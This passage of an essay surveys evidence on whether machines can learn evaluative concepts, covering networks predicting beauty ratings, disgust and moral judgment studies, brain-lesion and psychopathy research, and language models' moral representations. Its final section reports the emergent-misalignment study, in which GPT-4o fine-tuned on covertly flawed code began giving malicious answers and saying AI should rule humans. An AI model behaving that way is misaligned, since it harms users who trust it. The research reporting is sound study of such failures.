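*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tests how well networks that only process images can predict what people feel about pictures. Most of the 180 networks had learned from images alone or from images with category labels. Hundreds of people had rated the main set of 900 photographs for arousal (how stirring the picture is), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and beauty. A second set, of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, had ratings for beauty only. The paper gives the size of this second set as 562 images in one place and 512 in another.

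The researchers averaged each picture's ratings across everyone who had seen it, then fitted a readout from the network's representations to these averages. They predicted each picture's rating using a readout fitted to all the other pictures, so its own rating didn't contribute to the prediction. But human ratings did determine what the readout measured, which is the main difference between this experiment and the one on colour borders.

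The table shows the average results for the 72 networks that had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet.

| Rating | Correlation with the group average | Explainable variance explained | Raters who matched the group less well than the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.69 | 51% | 78% |
| Valence | 0.66 | 45% | 17% |
| Beauty | 0.75 | 57% | 74% |
| Beauty (second set) | 0.67 | 61% | 100% |

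"Explainable variance" allows for noise in the ratings. If the raters are split into two halves at random, the halves' average ratings will not match perfectly, and no model can be expected to match the ratings better than the halves match each other. For beauty in the main set, the two halves correlated at 0.989, after a standard correction for each half being smaller than the whole group. Squaring the networks' correlation of 0.746 gives 0.557, and dividing that by 0.989 squared gives 57%. The best network trained only on images and category labels explained 73%, averaged over the four rows. The scores are slightly inflated, because Conwell and colleagues report the score of whichever layer of each network predicted best.

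The results are more mixed when the networks are compared with individual raters. For arousal and beauty, an average network was closer to the group than most people were. For valence, the rating nearest to a plain verdict of good or bad, 83% of people were closer to the group than the average network was. Even this comparison gave the networks an advantage, because their readouts were trained on the group average, whereas each person reported their own feelings. People might well have done better if they had been trying to guess the group's ratings.

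Networks trained on the same photographs without category labels predicted the ratings about as well as those trained with labels. Training itself mattered a lot, though, and in every case a network with random settings did worse than the trained version of the same network.

Networks can also pick up people's feelings from captions. A network called CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images paired with captions, explained 87% of the explainable variance. Conwell and colleagues point out that its captions presumably included phrases like "a picture of a beautiful sunset", so its training data may have contained people's verdicts. An earlier preprint, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024), compared networks with the same design and the same 15 million images. Adding captions to the image training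 raised the score for beauty by about 7 percentage points, while replacing the image training with captions made no reliable difference. The preprint also tested how well beauty could be predicted from machine-written captions of the rated pictures alone. The best combination reached about 60%, against 83% for the version of CLIP used on the pictures themselves, so short descriptions seem to leave out much of what makes a picture beautiful to people.

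They argue that if a simple readout is accurate, the brain's process for judging beauty need be no more complicated than one further step from representations like these. That is reasonable as a claim about complexity, but it leaves open which step to take, which the researchers learned from the ratings.

### What the representation contains and what the readout decides

A readout can predict beauty ratings well even if the network doesn't have the concept of beauty. The information needed to judge beauty can be present in a representation without anything in the network singling out beauty in particular. Turning that information into a concept requires choosing one function of the representation out of many, and in these experiments the ratings determined which one.

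Conwell and colleagues predicted arousal, valence and beauty from the same representations by fitting a separate readout for each. They also fitted a separate readout for each rater. These readouts' predictions correlated with the person's beauty ratings at 0.43 on average, ranging from 0.67 for the most predictable person to slightly below zero for the least. People with typical tastes were easier to predict. The representations were the same for every rater, so the differences came from the ratings used to fit each readout.

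The choice of pictures matters as much as the choice of people. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a readout to the beauty of landscapes in one set of images and tested it on landscapes in the other, the correlation was about 0.45 or 0.47, depending on which set they fitted it to. In the second set, readouts fitted and tested on faces did better than those for any other kind of picture, with an average correlation of 0.88. But a readout fitted to faces had a correlation of only 0.06 with the beauty of pictures in the main set. Perhaps it had learned something specific to faces, such as smooth skin or symmetry, that doesn't help much with a picture of a lake. To a developer who tested this readout only on more faces, the network would have seemed to have an excellent grasp of beauty.

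People also have to determine which direction of the readout counts as beautiful. Multiplying its output by −1 would reverse the ranking, putting the ugliest pictures first just as consistently. If a community found sunsets dreary and loved crumbling concrete, a readout fitted to its ratings using the same network might work as well as ours.

The predictions still depend heavily on the networks' representations. A simple readout could not predict the ratings of new pictures if beautiful things had nothing in common except that people find them beautiful. So *average* beauty, at least for photographs, is not shapeless in the features that these networks learn from ordinary vision training. That training therefore seems to give some of the reduction in human judgements that Wynn and colleagues got from human-like similarities. But the averages still required at least 90,000 individual ratings,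 because at least 100 people rated the beauty of each of the 900 pictures.

Cruelty would probably be harder than beauty, because what makes an act cruel often can't be seen in the act itself, as with the refused chocolate, whereas what makes a photograph beautiful is largely visible in it.

### Do networks agree more about beautiful pictures?

Ratings might be less necessary if networks set beautiful things apart on their own, as the object-recognition network seems to do with colours. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak 2025) may offer some evidence that they do. Rusnak took photographs that people had rated for aesthetic quality and measured how similarly different networks represented them, using the same nearest-neighbour comparison as Huh and colleagues. The networks' representations were more alike for beautiful photographs than for ugly or middling ones. This held for a network that had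 learned from images alone as well as for several that had learned from captions, one of them Chinese.

Rusnak concludes that beauty has a basis in reality and isn't merely a social construction. He thinks networks detect a real order in beautiful pictures, though people have helped by making, choosing and captioning them. If he is right, the convergence argument has support for at least one evaluative concept.

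But other things could produce the same result. Photographs that people rate highly may also be sharper, better lit and more likely to have a single obvious subject, which would make them easier for any network to place. They may also resemble the pictures that fill the networks' training sets, or fall into more distinct groups, such as sunsets and portraits, which would make it easier for networks to agree on nearest neighbours. The Chinese captions and the network without captions make it less likely that English words like "beautiful" explain the result, but they don't rule out sharpness or similarity to the training pictures.

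More basically, networks can represent beautiful pictures in similar ways without representing them *as* beautiful. Suppose that two librarians arrange their cookbooks in nearly the same order but their poetry quite differently. We could conclude that cookbooks are easier to arrange, but not that either librarian can tell which recipes taste good. Similarly, two networks might both place one sunset next to another, and one portrait next to another, without either network representing sunsets and portraits as the pictures people admire. The human raters had sorted the photographs into beautiful and ugly before the comparison began.

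A better test would use photographs matched for sharpness, subject and familiarity, and check whether networks still agree more on the beautiful ones. A harder test would hide the ratings, have someone pick out the pictures on which networks agree most, and then ask people whether those are the beautiful ones. If they were, the networks' agreement would be enough to identify the beautiful pictures, although a person would still have to say that "beautiful" was the word for them.

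## Studies of people: emotion, missing senses and shared norms

Whether a machine would need human emotions to learn "cruel" depends partly on what emotions do in people. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that emotional intuitions cause moral judgements, and that reasoning mostly justifies verdicts people have already reached. His view fits Prinz's theory that emotions are the responses that define moral concepts. If Haidt was right, giving people an emotion unrelated to the case they are judging should change their verdict.

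### Disgust in the laboratory

Most experimenters chose disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that anger usually already involves the thought that someone has done wrong, whereas a rotten smell can disgust a person without that thought.

In the earliest published experiment, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often". They then condemned misdeeds more severely when the description contained that word. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues found that a bad smell, a filthy room, a disgusting memory and a film clip could each make people's judgements harsher. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, then asked how wrong various acts were, such as shoplifting and eating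 one's own dead dog. On average, the bitter-drink group's judgements were 1.09 standard deviations harsher than the water group's. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the bitter-drink group would be harsher than a random person from the water group about 78% of the time.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, many of them unpublished, with about 5,000 participants. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which means a disgusted person would judge more harshly than someone in the comparison group only 53% of the time. The unpublished experiments showed almost no effect, and among the published ones the small studies tended to report the largest effects, which suggests that journals had mostly published the successful experiments. When they applied a standard correction for this bias to the published studies, the effect disappeared.

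| Evidence on passing disgust | Size | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Eskine and colleagues, bitter drink against water | 57 people | 1.09 |
| Landy and Goodwin, all studies | 50 studies | 0.11 |
| Published studies only | 31 studies | 0.17 |
| Published studies, corrected | 31 studies | −0.01 |

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the bitter-drink experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people. People rated the drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, against 1.4 for water. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. If disgust made people harsher, the fruit-punch drinkers should not have been the harshest. The researchers could rule out an overall effect as large as 0.30 standard deviations in either direction.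 They could conclude less about political conservatives, who had shown the strongest effect in the original, because the analysis included only 142 of them. Each person's ratings of the different acts also correlated rather weakly with one another, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested 1,412 people and found no direct effect either. Earlier studies had suggested that disgust mainly influences people who pay close attention to their bodies, but this study found no sign of that. When an unpleasant experience does make people judge more harshly, disgust may not be the reason. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. In their first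 study, the ice-water group judged most severely.

Schnall had also reported that feeling clean makes people more lenient. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated her two experiments with 208 and 126 people, where she had used 40 and 43. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports effects of −0.01 and 0.01, compared with her −0.60 and −0.85. In *Clean Data*, Schnall replied that the new participants had given so many extreme ratings that there was little room for a difference to appear. That worry is reasonable for those experiments, but it applies less well to the bitter-drink replications, where average ratings of about 70 left plenty of room at the top of the scale.

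The newest review, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini's *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), is more favourable to Haidt. It found an average effect of 0.30 in 61 studies of passing disgust. It included only peer-reviewed publications, and its list of studies contains neither the bitter-drink replications nor those of Johnson, Wortman and colleagues. It also counted attitudes such as religiosity and political orientation as moral outcomes. Given how small the effects in unpublished studies were in 2015, leaving them out probably raised the estimate. Passing disgust seems to make little difference to moral verdicts, and perhaps none.

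### Passing feelings and settled dispositions

These results count against the view that a momentary feeling drives each verdict. They count much less against a response-dependent theory of what "cruel" means, because on such a theory only responses in suitable circumstances matter, and a foul smell in the room makes the circumstances unsuitable. Similarly, orange juice tastes horrible just after you brush your teeth, but nobody concludes that the juice has changed. If smells had made people much harsher, a theorist could have called the effect a distortion, so the failure to find one is not a problem for the theory.

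The theory does not require people to feel anything while they judge. Someone with her eyes shut can say that ripe tomatoes are red, because she knows how they look to her when her eyes are open. Similarly, someone reading a story in a psychology experiment may judge that shoplifting is wrong without feeling angry. Her verdict may still depend on a settled tendency to be angry at theft, which she acquired long before the experiment and which a bitter drink would not change.

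The theory can still be tested despite this defence, because researchers can also measure settled dispositions. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how harshly they judge. Differences in sensitivity to disgust are therefore associated with about 5% of the variation in harshness.

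The correlation is real but hard to interpret. Landy and Goodwin point out that the causation could run the other way, since people who are strict about hygiene may notice more of the dirt that others leave behind. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that easily disgusted people differ in their non-moral judgements too, so some people may just react strongly to everything. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* adds that there is very little evidence that a lasting tendency to feel an emotion affects moral judgement in the same way as a passing episode of it. The correlation therefore can't rescue Haidt's claim about passing feelings, though the failed experiments don't rule out an effect of lasting tendencies.

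### Patients with frontal damage

A stronger test would be to permanently change someone's emotional dispositions and see whether her moral judgements changed as well. Brain injuries sometimes cause such changes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, is involved in processing emotion. Damage there can blunt people's feelings while leaving their intelligence and memory largely intact.

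*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that such patients are more likely than other people to endorse harming one person in order to help a greater number. Healthy people tend to sweat slightly when they consider such a choice, and those who sweat more are less willing to endorse the harm. The patients do not sweat in this way before they endorse the harm. The paper concludes that emotions appear to cause at least some moral judgements.

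According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, the patients typically judge dilemmas such as whether to cheat on one's taxes much as everyone else does, but differ when the person in the story would have to seriously injure somebody with her own hands. They also tend to judge by outcomes and neglect intentions. This matters more for a concept like "cruel", because a judge who neglected intentions would see little wrong in a failed attempt to humiliate someone. But these patients often have trouble recognising emotions and working out what other people think, so the cause may be poor understanding of other minds rather than loss of feeling.

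Other findings complicate the account of blunted emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like an exaggerated reaction. By contrast, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) examined people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save many, and skin measurements showed that they were more emotionally aroused. This fits the idea that arousal holds people back from such choices but does not prove it.

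Poor judgement of this kind need not come from an unwillingness to consider other people's feelings. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, showed photographs of child refugees to 13 patients with this damage, 13 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. Before each photograph, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% and 37% in the other groups. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and choosing to attend to someone's feelings does not show that one understands them. Patients with this damage do differ when helping takes effort. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* reports that 25 such patients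 exerted less force than the comparison groups to earn rewards for another person.

Unlike a machine, most of these patients learned words such as "cruel" when they had the usual feelings, before their injuries. Studying them can therefore show what emotion contributes to *using* a moral concept, but it reveals little about whether someone could learn one without emotion.

### Colour without sight

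People blind from birth learn the word "red" without seeing anything red. Locke told of a studious blind man who said that he finally understood scarlet, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. The story suggests that such a person can learn facts about colour but cannot really understand it.

In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found nearly the reverse. The blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also drew similar conclusions about the colours of unfamiliar objects. People don't need sight to understand that a car's colour is a matter of taste, while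 a stop sign's colour serves a purpose.

According to *Consensus Paper*, blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that people arrange the colours in a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who went blind early in life think red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

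Blind people miss some fine detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but none used colour when researchers asked them to sort the fruit and vegetables into groups.

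The results give some reason to hope that a machine can learn a response-dependent concept from other people's words. They also support the objection to the convergence argument, because blind people learn about colour from people who can see and could not have learned that bananas are yellow by handling them.

But the comparison with a machine is loose. A person born blind lacks both information about the light that reaches the eye and the experience that the light produces. She cannot apply "red" to an unfamiliar object unless she gets information about it from another person or a device. A machine with a camera has the information and may lack only the experience. Like the alien learner with its instruments, it could learn from people which surfaces they call red, then classify new objects without their help.

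In other ways a blind person is much better placed than a machine. She feels warmth, hears pitch and tastes sweetness, so she knows from experience what it is for two sensations to be alike. She can also ask questions, and her friends can tell her when her socks don't match. If a machine has no feelings, it would have to learn about cruelty without any comparable experience, such as being hurt.

### Psychopathy and the difference between kinds of wrong

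People with psychopathy seem closer to the machine's situation, because they can observe everything other people observe but reportedly care less about it. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour. Philosophers have often treated psychopaths as real examples of people who lack moral feeling, and psychologists have studied whether psychopaths know which acts are wrong.

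The usual test is whether people distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, from conventional ones, such as talking in class, which would be acceptable if the teacher allowed them. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of secure hospitals and found that the psychopaths did not draw the distinction normally. Surprisingly, they treated both sorts of act as wrong whatever the authorities permitted, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suggested that they might have been trying to make a good impression on people who could influence their release.

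Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, designed their test so that prisoners could not look virtuous by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half were conventional ones, and the prisoners had to decide which were which. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

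The test supports only this modest conclusion. Sorting clear cases into two groups is much easier than deciding whether a forgotten invitation was cruel. A prisoner or a machine could also do well by knowing which acts *other people* consider wrong regardless of the rules, just as Hare's hard-bitten man predicts what people will call kind without valuing kindness.

It is also doubtful that psychopathic people lack the relevant feelings altogether. Scheffer and colleagues mention research in which psychopathic offenders did not show empathy spontaneously but did when the experimenters encouraged it. If so, they can feel empathy but seldom do, and their knowledge of right and wrong may depend partly on that capacity. They have also felt anger and humiliation, and they grew up among people who scolded them. Their case suggests that people can know moral categories despite a severe lack of concern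 for others, but it cannot show that someone could acquire this knowledge with no feelings at all.

### What societies approve of

A learner without moral feelings would have an easier task if human approval followed a pattern. Prinz thought immoral acts were a hodgepodge, but the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks the pattern is cooperation, which takes several forms because living together poses several problems. He predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven sorts of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

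Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They searched anthropologists' descriptions of the ethics of 60 societies around the world for passages that mentioned any of the seven behaviours, and recorded whether people considered the behaviour good or bad. People considered it good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who openly stole from others, because it showed that he was not afraid of them. The case counted against respect for property, though the theft was arguably an act of bravery.

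Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral Universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each type of behaviour. They again found most of the seven types in most of the societies and in every region of the world, with minor differences between regions. Counting words distinguishes approval from disapproval less reliably than reading does, so the larger survey is better evidence that people everywhere moralise about these behaviours than that they all judge them the same way.

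The pattern gives some support to the convergence argument. Two hunters who can catch a deer together but only rabbits alone have a reason to cooperate whatever their species, and a learner that studied wolves or ants would find similar problems and some similar solutions. It could then guess what a human society would approve of before hearing anyone express approval. The pattern also resembles Boyd's property cluster, because the behaviours tend to support one another and can all be explained by the needs of creatures that live in groups.

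But the researchers were looking for cooperation, so the surveys could not have shown how much of morality the seven leave out. Many societies also moralise about food, sex and the treatment of the dead. It is also not obvious how cooperation would explain what is wrong with bear-baiting, since the bear is not a member of the group and never will be. The deleted simulated pet raises the same difficulty, although the child who loved it is a member of the group.

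People who agree about what is wrong may also feel differently about it. Salvo and colleagues reviewed studies of how much disgust people feel at moral violations. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations in 43 American studies, but only 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero, in eight studies from China, India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Eight studies are not many, and their results varied widely. But if their participants condemned the violations as firmly as the Americans did, disgust cannot be the response that defines wrongness for everyone. A theorist could still say that the shared response is a judgement, as Wright did, or that different emotions can serve the same function.

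The main limitation is that societies can agree about the seven behaviours in Curry's survey and still disagree about what to do when they conflict. Suppose a harbour master has one job to give, and his nephew wants it but a stranger would do it better. Helping family favours the nephew and fair division favours the stranger. Two towns that both approve of family loyalty and fairness would look identical in the survey, even if one would call the harbour master corrupt for hiring his nephew and the other would call him heartless for not doing so.

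Learning whether people approve or disapprove of each of the seven takes 7 bits if the learner starts with no idea. The surveys suggest that it could get these from almost any society. Learning how a society ranks the seven takes another 12.3 bits, because there are 5,040 possible orders. Even a ranking would be too crude, because people who put family first will usually make an exception when the job is to rescue sailors and their nephew cannot swim. A machine could learn how one town settles such cases from its gossip, court records and complaints about the harbour master, but it would need different records for the next town.

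## What language models have learned of human evaluation

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called **pretraining**. This writing includes gossip, court records and complaints from thousands of towns, and it is full of reactions. People complain that a landlord is a crook or that a stepmother was cruel, and others disagree. A model can't predict such text well without predicting the reactions. Most developers then train the model further, partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, which adds more reactions.

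When a language model applies "cruel" well, its success shows how much a system can learn from recorded human responses. It doesn't show that agreement about objects would have been enough, because no language model has learned about objects alone. Such a model would also be hard to build. Deleting every sentence like "that was cruel" from the training text would still leave words like "betray", "snatch" and "loiter", which carry evaluations of their own, and the writers' choices of which events were worth describing.

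### Good and bad from words alone

Text records some human responses much better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those of thousands of people, on the same 18 scales. Some scales were about the senses or the body, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their hands. Others were not, such as valence, which runs from bad to good. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

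Xu and colleagues then tested whether each model resembled individual people less than people resembled one another. They found no sign of a difference in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses, 4 of 24 on sensory scales and 2 of 20 on movement scales. GPT-3.5's valence ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's averages. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported a correlation of only 0.27 for GPT-3.5 on how far people experience a thing by sight. GPT-4 reached 0.76 on that scale, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 was generally greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. That suggests training on images helped, although the two models may differ in other ways that OpenAI has not published.

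Smell and goodness may both depend on human responses, but people's writing conveys goodness far better than smell. This is not very surprising, since people constantly tell one another whether things are good but seldom mention which part of the body they use to interact with them. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) adds that language may already contain a good deal of sensory experience, so learning from text is not entirely separate from learning through the senses. Blind people's knowledge of colour suggests the same.

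Human ratings can teach a model some of what it doesn't learn from text. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. This raised the correlation between how the model and people arranged words by similarity from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so some of what the model learned was not tied to one language. But training on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's ratings. A model can evidently learn something about human experience in one format without being able to use it in another, which is a reason not to credit it with a concept based on a single test.

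The valence result is also about averages. A model could know that people rate "murder" as bad and "flower" as good without knowing whether it was cruel to forget an invitation. The human ratings were already public, so some may have been in the training text.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on two tasks. In one, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 qualities, such as emotion and morality. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, whereas ratings from two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89.

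In the other task, the models listed whatever came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Asked about "justice", someone might mention a courtroom, the relief of being believed, or the word "fairness". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotion and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. They checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words. The best correlation between models and people was 0.37, against about 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better than small ones. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions less. A second set of words gave similar results.

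The models also converged, though different companies had built them, on lists that resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. This may be partly because models are trained to answer questions helpfully, and a helpful answer about justice reads more like a dictionary entry than a memory. Even so, the gap between the two tasks fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suspicion that models learn how evaluative words relate to other words without representing people well.

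### Moral concerns inside the models

Haidt and others have proposed that moral thinking draws on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these concerns in the internal numbers of 14 models, half of which had only been pretrained.

They collected about 200 short labelled scenarios for each moral concern, such as violations of loyalty, and averaged the model's representations of them. They subtracted the average for a contrasting set of scenarios from each of these averages to get a direction in the model's representation space. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without the labels, and measured how far along each direction its representations of the posts lay.

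In all seven pretrained models, posts about a concern lay further along its direction than the comparison posts, by a modest 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In the weakest cases, a post about the concern would outscore a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from whichever layer of each model separated the posts best, which biases them upward. Later training by the developers strengthened some directions and weakened others. For example, it made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model.

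Yu and colleagues conclude that a structure of several moral concerns can emerge "from the statistical regularities of language alone". That is right if "alone" means without senses, a body or an upbringing. But the language included many people discussing loyalty and fairness, so the model's ability to tell the concerns apart may reflect how people write about them. The test also provides limited evidence about verdicts, because its labels record which concern a post raises. A system could recognise that a post is about loyalty without being able to tell whether the writer's friend was disloyal.

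When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's internal numbers along one of these directions, its answers to a questionnaire about moral values shifted roughly in proportion to the push, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The directions therefore affect the models' answers and are not just correlated with them. However, the answers were still only opinions about moral statements.

### When one detail changes

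A researcher can distinguish knowledge of people's average reactions from the ability to apply a concept by changing one detail of a case and checking whether the model's verdict changes as people's verdicts do. The story of the refused chocolate is a test of the same kind.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how context changes models' judgments of 302 moral dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced strangers with the agent's family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

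People's judgments shifted in the same direction as the models', but for different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties raised support for breaking the rule by 12 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit benefits by 8. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

The table gives results for four models. The first column of figures shows how often the model's answer to the original dilemma (break the rule, keep it, or unsure) matched people's. The other columns show how strongly the model's shifts across the dilemmas correlated with people's.

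| Model | Agreement on the original dilemmas | Benefits spelled out | Vivid suffering | Family in place of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (a small open model) | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people least on the original dilemmas, but its verdicts shifted most like theirs in two of the three columns. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on the original cases doesn't imply agreement about what should change a verdict. The conclusion is plausible, and it matters to anyone who tests a model on a fixed list of cases, but the human evidence behind it is thin. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must be about 0.45 to differ reliably from zero, and most of those in the table are lower. The dilemmas were also chosen to be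 hard ones that people disagree about.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, varied the narrator's feelings instead. They took 4,678 contested situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, added an emotion to each, and asked seven models to rate the act from 1 to 7. In one situation, the narrator bought a purebred puppy rather than adopting from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse".

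A small model, Qwen-3-8B, rated acts 1.21 points higher on average with a positive emotion and 1.15 points lower with a negative one. GPT-5.1's ratings moved by only 0.12 and 0.24 points. Saim and Jiang also used sets of nearly identical claims, some reasonable and some not. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Negative emotions made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the sets, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

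Four people rated 100 of the forum situations. Their ratings rose by 0.20 on average with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones, and Saim and Jiang infer that people don't make the models' mistake. Four people are too few to establish that, especially as the effect of negative emotions ranged from −0.26 for one person to +0.85 for another.

Some of these shifts may not be mistakes. In the disgust experiments, the judge had a feeling unrelated to the case, whereas here the feeling belongs to the person who acted. Some of the altered versions began with "Out of" and an emotion, which states a motive, and someone deciding whether an adult was cruel to refuse the chocolate needs to know whether the motive was compassion or anger. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, which looks more like the way people treat an apology than like a crude association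 between bad feelings and bad acts. The reversals in the dinner claims are harder to defend, since feeling sad doesn't entitle anyone to a treat for cheating.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored or fed up with one's husband. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of the answers were malicious or otherwise alarming. Some recommended dangerous activities, and some said that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

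Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it. The effect also depended on the reply harming someone who had trusted it.

On one interpretation, the model has learned from people a general distinction between good and bad that covers sabotage, cruelty, tyranny and careless advice, so training it to do one bad thing moves it towards the bad end of the whole scale. Yudkowsky had not expected the result and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things had become entangled in a single central preference that even included writing secure code. If so, a developer might be able to move a model towards all of them at once.

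On the other interpretation, the model has learned about kinds of speaker. To predict text, it has to infer what kind of person is writing, since a spiteful person's next sentence differs from a kind person's. The flawed code is evidence about the writer, and the model goes on to produce what such a writer would say about boredom and husbands. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers reported that one feature of the model's internal activity had a large influence on the effect. This feature, which they called a "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better.

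The security-class control seems to favour the second interpretation, because the code was equally bad and only the writer's apparent character had changed. But someone who prefers the first can reply that teaching a class is not a bad act. The two interpretations are hard to separate because human writers sort characters into good and bad.

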